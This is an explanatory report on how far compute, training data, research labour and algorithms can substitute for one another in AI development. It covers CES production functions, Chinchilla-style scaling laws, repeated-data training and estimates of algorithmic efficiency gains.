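# Estimating how far compute, data and algorithms can replace one another in AI progress

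## Production functions and the elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution is an economic measure of how easily one input to production can replace another. John Hicks introduced it in 1932 and Joan Robinson did so independently in 1933, according to the HET Website's essay *The Elasticity of Substitution*. They applied it to workers and machines. Researchers who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to the inputs to AI development, chiefly computing power ("compute"), data and research staff. If better methods or more researchers can make up for missing compute, AI can keep improving when chips run short; otherwise, the supply of chips limits how fast AI can improve.

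### What goes into a model

Most general-purpose AI models begin with pretraining. Developers train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, adjusting the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining compute is the number of calculations performed during this process. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

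Data are the training examples. Their quality matters as well as their quantity, so teams put a lot of labour into removing duplicates and harmful material. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year and now include some synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations generate.

Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into performance, such as the design of the network and the training procedure. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. GPT-5, for example, outperforms OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI likely used less compute to train it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed falls by half.

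In post-training, developers refine the pretrained model by training it further on examples from a chosen field, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). This stage has traditionally needed less compute than pretraining and a lot of human labour, some of which synthetic data is replacing.

Extra compute can also improve a model's answers at inference, when the finished model is run, because the model can work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more pretraining compute. So developers already trade these inputs against one another, but how far they can do so is an open question.

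### Marginal products, isoquants and σ

A production function gives the most output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. Here, F(K, L) is the output from K units of compute and L units of labour. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of labour when compute stays the same. In calculus, it is the partial derivative of F with respect to L, written F_L. The marginal product of compute is F_K, the partial derivative with respect to K.

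The output elasticity of labour is the percentage rise in output from one percent more labour. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, recommends percentages because they do not depend on the units. That helps when one input is measured in people and the other in chip-hours.

An isoquant is the curve of all input combinations that give the same output. A laboratory that moves along its isoquant gives up some compute and adds just enough labour to stay level. Usually each further cut in compute costs more labour than the last, because compute becomes more valuable at the margin as it gets scarcer. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to relative marginal value:

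σ = (percentage change in K/L) ÷ (percentage change in F_L/F_K), with output unchanged

A company that minimises its costs sets the ratio of marginal products equal to the ratio of prices, so σ also describes how the company responds to prices. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, the company uses roughly 20% more compute per researcher at σ = 2 and roughly 5% more at σ = 0.5. Economists call two inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. When one of two gross substitutes becomes relatively more expensive, the company shifts so far towards the other that the more expensive input's share of spending falls. With gross complements that share rises, because the company still needs the more expensive input.

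### The CES formula

Nothing forces σ to be the same at every mix of inputs. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow worked out in 1961 which production functions do have that property, and economists call these CES functions, for constant elasticity of substitution. With two inputs, and on the assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output, the formula is:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

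The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and shows how much compute counts relative to labour. Dividing one marginal product by the other shows why σ is constant here:

F_L/F_K = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/L)^(1/σ)

A one percent change on the left always goes with a σ percent change in K/L, wherever on the curve the company starts.

The family has three special cases. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so output equals the smaller of K and L and the isoquants are L-shaped. Lorries and drivers are an example, since a second driver adds no deliveries without a second lorry. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), whose isoquants are gentle curves. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who introduced it in 1928. As σ grows without limit, the formula approaches the weighted sum γK + (1 − γ)L, in which the inputs are perfect substitutes and the isoquants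 are straight lines.

Many writers on AI report ρ (rho) instead of σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Under this convention, a negative ρ means the inputs are complements and a positive ρ means they are substitutes. Some economics sources, including HET Website, define ρ with the opposite sign, so that σ = 1/(1 + ρ). A value of ρ is therefore ambiguous unless the convention is known.

### Ten times the labour on the same compute

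In this example, compute and labour have equal weights (γ = 0.5), and units are chosen so that compute, labour and output all start at 1. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), about 1.8. At σ = 1, output is the square root of 10, about 3.2. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², about 4.3.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10× labour | Output with 100× labour | Output with unlimited labour | Output elasticity of labour after the tenfold rise |
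|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 0.76 |
| ∞ | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit | 0.91 |

The last column shows how σ differs from an output elasticity, which is easy to confuse with it. An output elasticity measures how much a little more of one input raises output at the current mix, while σ determines how that effect changes as the input becomes plentiful. At the starting point, the output elasticity of labour is 0.5 whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2, meaning that one percent more labour gives half a percent more output. Someone who saw only small changes around that point could not tell the three functions apart. After the tenfold rise in labour, its output elasticity has fallen to 0.09 at σ = 0.5 and risen to 0.76 at σ = 2.

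A large output elasticity for researchers is no evidence that they can easily replace compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the elasticity of substitution σ is 1 whether labour's output elasticity is 0.9 or 0.1.

### The ceiling when inputs are complements

At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, adding labour can at most double output. Output is 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), and as L grows, the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero, leaving 1/(0.5/K), or 2K. Ten times the labour raises output to 1.8 times its starting level, nine-tenths of the limit, so further labour adds little. For the same reason, if the laboratory loses half its compute, no finite amount of extra labour can fully restore output. Doubling labour would restore it at σ = 1, and about 1.7 times the labour would be enough at σ = 2.

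The general case works the same way. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ goes to zero as labour grows. Only γK^ρ remains inside the brackets, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives the ceiling:

F(K, L) < K × (1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling, but at σ = 1 with equal weights, raising output a hundredfold takes ten thousand times the labour.

The height of the ceiling depends on σ and the weight γ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a company minimises its costs and returns to scale are constant, each input's output elasticity equals its share of spending. In the units used here, γ is therefore compute's initial share of the budget. At σ = 0.5, output can rise to at most four times its starting level if that share is a quarter, and by at most a third if it is three-quarters.

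The ceiling is also extremely sensitive to σ. With equal weights, it is 2 for σ = 0.5, 16 for σ = 0.8 and 512 for σ = 0.9. All three values count as "complements", so a forecaster learns little from that label alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the formula to AI research with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. The equal-weights formula gives a ceiling of 32, and getting halfway there, to a factor of 16, takes about 14,000 times the original labour.

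Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same logic to whole economies, with tasks as the inputs. They call complementary tasks "weak links", because even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Within each task, however, their model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes. Once companies can move tasks from people to machines, the elasticity between total capital and total labour differs from the elasticity between tasks. The value of σ therefore depends on what counts as an input and on how much time producers have to reorganise. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. That estimate may not apply to AI laboratories, which combine different inputs to make a different product.

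The CES form is a strong assumption at the extremes. With σ = 2 and equal weights, a lab that lost all its compute would still produce a quarter of its original output, which is implausible for AI research. A σ above 1 can therefore describe moderate changes in the mix of inputs well but fail for very large ones.

With three or more inputs, the standard CES formula assigns the same σ to every pair, so it cannot describe a case where synthetic data easily replaces human text while nothing replaces chips. Economists have several rival definitions of σ for this setting, and HET Website notes that two inputs can be substitutes under one definition and complements under another. Much of the work on AI avoids the problem by grouping inputs into pairs.

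### Capability and research are separate questions

The question of substitution arises at two levels, and Cunningham and colleagues give each its own production function. At the capability level, developers combine training compute, data and algorithms, and the output is the capability of the resulting model. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's performance to its size, data and compute, belong to this level. At the research level, human researchers and AI systems produce better algorithms using experimental compute, which is compute for research runs rather than for the final training of a released model.

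Compute is an input at both levels, but more is spent on it for research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About a tenth went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

How easily inputs can replace one another in producing AI capabilities doesn't determine how easily they can do so in research. A common simplification defines effective compute as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical training compute. Under this simplification, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute at any scale, so better algorithms can substitute for more training compute without limit. But the research that produces those algorithms also requires compute. If researchers and experiments are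 strong complements, extra researchers soon run out of experiments to learn from, and algorithms improve only as fast as the compute available for experiments allows.

The reverse inference also fails. Even if researchers could easily substitute for experiments, so that algorithms improved quickly on a fixed stock of chips, capability could still stall if high-quality data ran short and nothing could replace it.

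A ceiling at the capability level limits how good a model can get from the inputs at hand, whereas a ceiling on research limits the pace of improvement, because developers keep the methods that research produces. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the rate of algorithmic improvement as a function of a CES combination of research compute and labour. When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, that combined research effort has an upper bound, but algorithms can keep improving. The bound may also be high. At Forethought's 30-fold limit, a year of progress at the present rate would take about twelve days.

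Reasoning alone does not show whether the research-level σ is above or below 1, and Whitfill and Wu give arguments for both. It could be above 1 because researchers with more time can save compute by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully and trying ideas at small scale first. But ideas eventually need testing, and some tests take a great deal of compute however well they are designed, which suggests a σ below 1. Measurement should settle the question, although researchers, chips and training runs have all grown together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

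Forecasters care about the capability level because spending on ever-larger training runs may slow, and further gains would then depend more on algorithms. They care about the research level because AI systems may come to supply vast amounts of research labour while chips stay scarce. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI progress would go with a million AIs working on it, each better than the best human researchers.

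## Trading model size, training data and compute in scaling laws

Substitution is easier to measure at the capability level than in research, because a laboratory can train hundreds of small models with different mixes of inputs and compare them. Scaling laws summarise such experiments. For language models, they usually relate model size, training data and loss. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network. Training data, D, is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

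### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The law takes its nickname from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and was trained with about the same compute.

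*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a figure in the original paper. The new fit gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.974, of which 1.817 is E, 0.082 comes from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. Unlimited parameters would remove only the 0.082, so the loss could not fall below 1.892 without more data.

Compute enters through the cost of training. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process and another four to adjust the parameters, so training compute C is roughly 6ND. A fixed compute budget therefore buys either a large model trained on few tokens or a small one trained on many. The best mix is the one at which one percent more parameters lowers the loss by as much as one percent more tokens:

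α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases, whereas developers had been putting most extra compute into model size. The ratio used for their Chinchilla model, about 20 training tokens per parameter, became a rule of thumb.

### The elasticity implied by the formula

The formula becomes a production function once output is defined as a measure that rises when loss falls, such as a test score or the negative of the loss. The choice of measure doesn't affect σ. Changing the measure multiplies the marginal products of N and D by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The isoquants also stay the same, because models with equal loss still have equal output. Output elasticities do change with the measure.

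To find σ, let x stand for A/N^α and y for B/D^β. The marginal product of size is then αx/N and that of data is βy/D. Along an isoquant x + y is constant, so a small move that raises the logarithm of N by βy × t must lower the logarithm of D by αx × t. The logarithm of N/D rises by (αx + βy) × t. The logarithm of the ratio of marginal products, F_D/F_N, rises by that amount plus αβ(x + y) × t. Dividing the first change by the second gives:

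σ = (αx + βy) / [αx + βy + αβ(x + y)]

At the compute-optimal mix αx equals βy, and the expression shrinks to:

σ = 2/(2 + α + β)

Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes σ about 0.76 at the optimum. That value is this report's own calculation from their exponents, as are the other values of σ below. Elsewhere σ varies a little but always lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β), which are 0.75 and 0.78 here. Model size and data are therefore gross complements, though fairly mild ones. If α and β are equal, the formula is a CES function with ρ = −α.

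The estimate of σ is not very sensitive to the exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published fit noticeably worse. Their own exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a σ of 0.74. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, and shifting both by that much would change σ by only 0.01.

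Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper was ambiguous about how many parameters each model had, with discrepancies of up to 15.2%. The exponents and the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter barely changed whichever count they used. When they deliberately distorted the counts by adding or subtracting a constant, the parameter exponent α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With the data exponent β near 0.37, the elasticity of substitution σ stays between 0.70 and 0.78 across that range.

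*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits scaling laws for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of predicting text from left to right. It reports exponents similar to Chinchilla's, so σ is similar too, but the best mix uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and a correspondingly smaller model. A change in training method can therefore alter how much data and model size a developer needs without making one a better replacement for the other.

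The formula behind all these fits assumes that size and data are complements, because any positive α and β put σ below 1. The experiments determine only how strong the complementarity is. The formula is also less reliable outside the range of the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula describes the original Chinchilla runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions of large runs from small ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

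### Reaching the same loss with less data

A developer who can obtain only half the data planned for a compute-optimal training run can still reach the same loss by training a larger model. In the original fit, the data term at the optimum is α/(α + β), or 55%, of the loss above E, whatever the scale of the run. Halving the data multiplies that term by 2^0.28, or 1.21, which raises it to 67% of the planned run's loss above E. The size term must then shrink from 45% to 33%, which requires 2.4 times the parameters. Compute rises only 1.2-fold because the larger model processes half as many tokens.

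| Data, relative to the optimum | Model size needed, original fit | Compute needed, original fit | Compute needed, fit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.4× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| One quarter | 12× | 3.1× | 4.3× |
| One eighth | 12,000× | 1,500× | no amount suffices |
| Least data that can work | – | 11.7% | 14.0% |

The first cut in data requires little extra compute because compute is at its minimum at the optimum and changes slowly nearby. With an eighth of the optimal data, the data term takes up 98% of the permitted loss, leaving 2% for the model-size term. Below about 12%, the data term exceeds the permitted loss, and no model is large enough to compensate.

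The figure of 1,500 is very sensitive to the exponents used. The unrounded original exponents give about 2,000, and the later fit rules out an eighth. Either way, no developer could pay for it. The entries for a half and a quarter are much less sensitive.

Even so, the formula probably understates the harm from severe data shortages. The quarter-data case starts from 20 tokens per parameter and ends with only 0.4. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with ratios below 0.4 from their main fit because some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. They could not explain the higher losses.

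In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens in a single pass and found that the loss rose from 4.87 with 72 million parameters to 5.30 with 1.4 billion. The formula can't represent this increase, because in it the loss always falls as model size grows.

Developers more often make the opposite trade, training a model smaller than the optimum on more data. By the original fit, a model half the optimal size needs 2.4 times the data and, again, 1.2 times the compute to reach the same loss, but each use then costs about half as much. For this reason, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Some developers train on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim,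 Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

That practice uses up data faster. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, far more slowly than training compute.

### Repeating the data

The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new. A developer short of text can train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this option for language models. The researchers trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs.

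Repeating training data a few times barely increases a model's loss. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Under the single-pass formula, making up for having three-quarters less data would have taken about three times the compute.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with effective data, D′. With U distinct tokens and R repeats after the first pass:

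D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

They estimated R* at about 15. At that value, four epochs on a dataset are worth as much as one epoch on 3.7 times as much fresh data, sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5 times, and unlimited epochs are worth at most 16 times. Training eight times on an eighth of the desired data is worth 82% of the full amount, so a shortage that would be prohibitive in a single pass becomes manageable.

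It does not follow that the 12% floor falls by a factor of 16. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly discounted parameters beyond the number suited to the distinct data, and found that excess parameters lost value even faster than repeated tokens. In a separate set of runs on 100 million tokens, they got the lowest loss with 20 to 60 times the usual parameters and epochs. Compute replaced data in these runs, but very inefficiently, since cutting the loss by more than half took about 7,000 times the compute of the ordinary single-pass run.

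Mixing computer code into scarce natural-language data doubled the effective number of tokens, even on tests of natural language alone.

Later experiments have shown that repeating training text too many times can make a model worse, whereas under the 2023 law extra repeats may become useless but never harmful. The model starts to memorise the repeated text and predicts new text less accurately, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this but left it out of their formula.

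*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting. Repeated tokens still reduce the data term, but each repeat also adds some loss, and this penalty grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to distinct data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compared several laws for repeated data and found that one with an explicit overfitting penalty generally fitted best. With such a penalty, enlarging the model past a certain point raises the loss, so the marginal product of model size becomes negative.

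### Training methods for scarce data

The point at which overfitting begins depends on how developers train. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They first followed standard practice, choosing the best number of epochs for each model size. Increasing the parameter count tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75.

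They then strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, the loss always fell as model size increased, approaching 3.43.

Next they trained several models independently on the same data and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match that.

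Part of the gain is extrapolated. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as standard training would with 3.75 times the data. It had 35 parameters per training token, whereas the Chinchilla rule calls for one parameter per 20 tokens. The advantage over standard training held in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, far fewer than the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla.

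An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can be trained to keep most of its benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the real data. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. When they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens outscored a single model trained in the default way on all 73 billion.

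The model-generated text is a kind of synthetic data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that synthetic data can partly replace real data, but not the diverse real-world data needed for rare cases and new fields. They want economists to treat data as an input in its own right, and describe its elasticities with other inputs as "empirically undetermined".

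Better training methods lower the loss at which training plateaus, but they do not remove the plateau. With 200 million tokens, the loss levels off at 3.75, 3.43 or 3.17 depending on the method, and more compute does not lower it further. Each method in effect multiplies the data by some factor. The plateau is stronger evidence of complementarity than the Chinchilla exponents are, because it appears in the losses without assuming a joint formula for model size and data.

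Xu and colleagues directly measured how model size and data interact. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of data, from 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), weight decay and number of passes through the data.

If the Chinchilla formula were right, extra data would lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. In the experiment the benefit grew with size, since a small model cannot make use of everything in a larger dataset. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a formula, which they call SoftQ, in which size and data interact. With N and U in billions, their fit is:

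L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

When fitted to the three smaller datasets alone, SoftQ predicted losses on the largest with a typical error of 0.006. The Chinchilla formula, fitted the same way, had a typical error of 0.031. SoftQ was also clearly better on the results of Kim and colleagues.

The outer power of 0.179 only rescales the loss, so it doesn't affect σ. The exponents inside the brackets give a σ between 0.56 and 0.59, and the exponents fitted to the results of Kim and colleagues give one between 0.41 and 0.52. Both ranges are well below Chinchilla's 0.74 to 0.76.

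Part of the difference comes from what counts as data. U is the number of distinct tokens, which the developer has already repeated as often as is useful, so a larger model is a weaker replacement for missing data. If the two terms in the brackets start out equal, a developer can cut distinct data to no less than 37% of its starting amount under SoftQ. The same calculation with the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues gives 15%.

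Xu and colleagues also tested a new training method that uses more compute per step, in which the model learns from each text both as written and with some words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, the method helped as much as having about 1.3 times the data at 200 million to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times at 100 million. These experiments are small, and nobody has shown that the same values of σ hold at the scale of leading models.

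### An experiment with three inputs

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimated a production function for image classifier quality to find out how much accuracy a company should buy when it automates visual tasks. They experimented with fine-tuning, a form of post-training that prepares a model for a particular job.

The researchers deliberately varied the inputs across 80 settings, combining four model sizes (7,300 to 87.8 million parameters), five amounts of data (13 to 1,300 images per category) and four levels of difficulty (2 to 500 categories). Training steps were a third input alongside model size and data, which separates the effect of new images from the effect of longer training on the same ones. Because the inputs did not all grow together, the researchers could estimate the contribution of each.

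Their formula extends Chinchilla's. It has one term each for data, training steps and model size, and its exponents depend on the number of categories. It explained 96% of the variation in a held-out fifth of the observations. At 100 categories, the fitted exponents are about 0.32 for data, 0.48 for steps and 0.43 for size. With these exponents, σ for any two inputs is between 0.68 and 0.76 when the third is held fixed, which is close to the values for language models.

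The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The exponent for model size is imprecise, and with only two categories the exponent for data is almost zero, so extra images hardly helped. More importantly, Li and colleagues point out that their formula makes the inputs complements by construction, and that computer scientists seem to assume this implicitly. Deliberately varying the inputs yields better estimates of the exponents, but it cannot test an assumption built into the formula. Testing it would require a formula that also allows σ above 1, such as a CES function with ρ left free.

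## Measuring algorithmic progress as a saving in compute

Scaling laws describe what a developer can get from one set of training methods. Those methods also improve from year to year, and researchers usually express the improvement as a saving in compute. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. A method that reaches a given loss with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

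Suppose that reaching a certain loss took 10^24 arithmetic operations in 2022 and only 10^23 in 2024. Algorithmic efficiency then rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. A developer who uses 10^24 operations in 2024 has an effective compute of 10^25 operations at 2022 efficiency.

### What compute does not explain

Economists measure technical progress in much the same way. In 1957 Robert Solow took the growth of American output and subtracted the part that growth in capital and labour could explain. Economists call what is left the Solow residual. Algorithmic efficiency is also a residual, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) describes what forecasters call algorithmic progress as "the remainder after compute". A residual includes everything that the measured inputs leave out, along with any errors in measuring them. In AI that can mean better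 training data, help from larger models, and practice on the kinds of questions in the tests.

Solow could measure output in dollars, but loss and test scores have no comparable unit. A researcher therefore first needs a curve that relates performance to compute, and uses it to convert an improvement in performance into the extra compute that would have produced the same improvement. Any error in the curve carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

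Effective compute also implies a particular production function:

capability = g(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

Here g is any increasing function. Along an isoquant the product of efficiency and compute is constant, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so σ is 1 whatever g is. Efficiency and compute can then replace each other without limit, so a laboratory with a millionth of the compute used for today's best models could match them if its algorithms were a million times as efficient.

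Estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that better algorithms multiply effective compute by a constant factor, so they cannot confirm it. Researchers calculate efficiency as the factor that makes an old model's compute equivalent to a new one's, and they can find such a factor for almost any two models. The formula would fail only if the same pair of methods gave different factors at different scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains do vary with scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises a related difficulty, which is that the extra compute old methods need to match new ones may differ from the compute new methods save in matching old ones.

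### The 2012–2023 estimate

Most forecasts have started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper adapts a method from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which found that better algorithms mattered about as much as more compute for image classifiers.

Ho and colleagues gathered test results for more than 400 language models on two collections of Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They took the results from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. The method needs each model's loss on the test text, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and they had all four for 231 models. They kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

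They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced model size and data with "effective" amounts that grow with time:

N_eff = N × e^(nt) and D_eff = D × e^(dt)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

In these formulas, t is the number of years since a base year, and n and d are the rates at which better methods increase effective model size and effective data. If a 2021 model has a lower loss than a 2017 model with the same size and data, the difference counts as four years of progress in methods. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d on top of any growth in physical compute. For example, if better methods doubled effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

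Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by fitting each to all the models but one and predicting the result for the one left out. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test text but a single set of exponents and growth rates. It leaves out E because the data were too noisy to estimate it precisely. This version accounts for about 91% of the variation in held-out results.

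With this version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study's estimate of roughly two- to sixfold a year. The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the median halving time was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

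In three of the versions, the exponents could change, so that newer methods could gain more from scale than older ones. These versions predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version. The historical data therefore could not show whether efficiency multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale or the saving depends on scale.

### Scaling and algorithms since 2014

Ho and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that better algorithms increased effective compute about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though no comparison between models in their dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold in total. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. Ho and colleagues also warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern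 methods could make extremely small models match much larger ones, which unlimited replacement of compute by algorithms would require.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in performance itself, using Shapley values. This technique from game theory adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the improvement from each. Between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one word at a time) and OpenAI's GPT-3, larger models and more data account for 81% of the improvement and algorithms for 19%. Across all the pairs of models compared, algorithms' share ranged from about 5% to 40% and was lower for later pairs. The researchers found no slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they think the most likely reason for the decline is that developers began to expand compute faster.

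These shares reflect how much each input happened to grow, and do not measure how well better algorithms could have made up for developers buying less compute.

The largest single advance was the transformer, the network design nearly all language models have used since its introduction in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), which is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

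The data behind these estimates end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they leave out post-training, which produced many later gains.

### Estimates since then

Later studies mostly judge models by benchmark scores instead of loss, which means they also capture some of the effect of post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an index that combines several benchmarks. Its main method assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, and any improvement beyond that line counts as better software. This gives a sixfold saving in training compute per year, ranging from twofold to 50-fold depending on the model family. An ordinary regression gives a 20-fold saving. Direct comparisons between models of similar ability give savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about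 tenfold.

Comparing models released close together can give badly wrong estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year. The gap almost certainly reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

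Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, chose instead to measure how quickly other developers reach an existing capability with less compute. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, fitted a trend through the models that had reached it with less pretraining compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute required fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Trends for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. After weighing other evidence, Scher expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

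Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At an annual rate, that is roughly a 40-fold saving.

Catching up is easier than advancing, because a developer can copy known methods and train on the output of stronger models. Critics of Scher's post added that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that newer models often do well by reasoning at length, which shifts compute from training to inference. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

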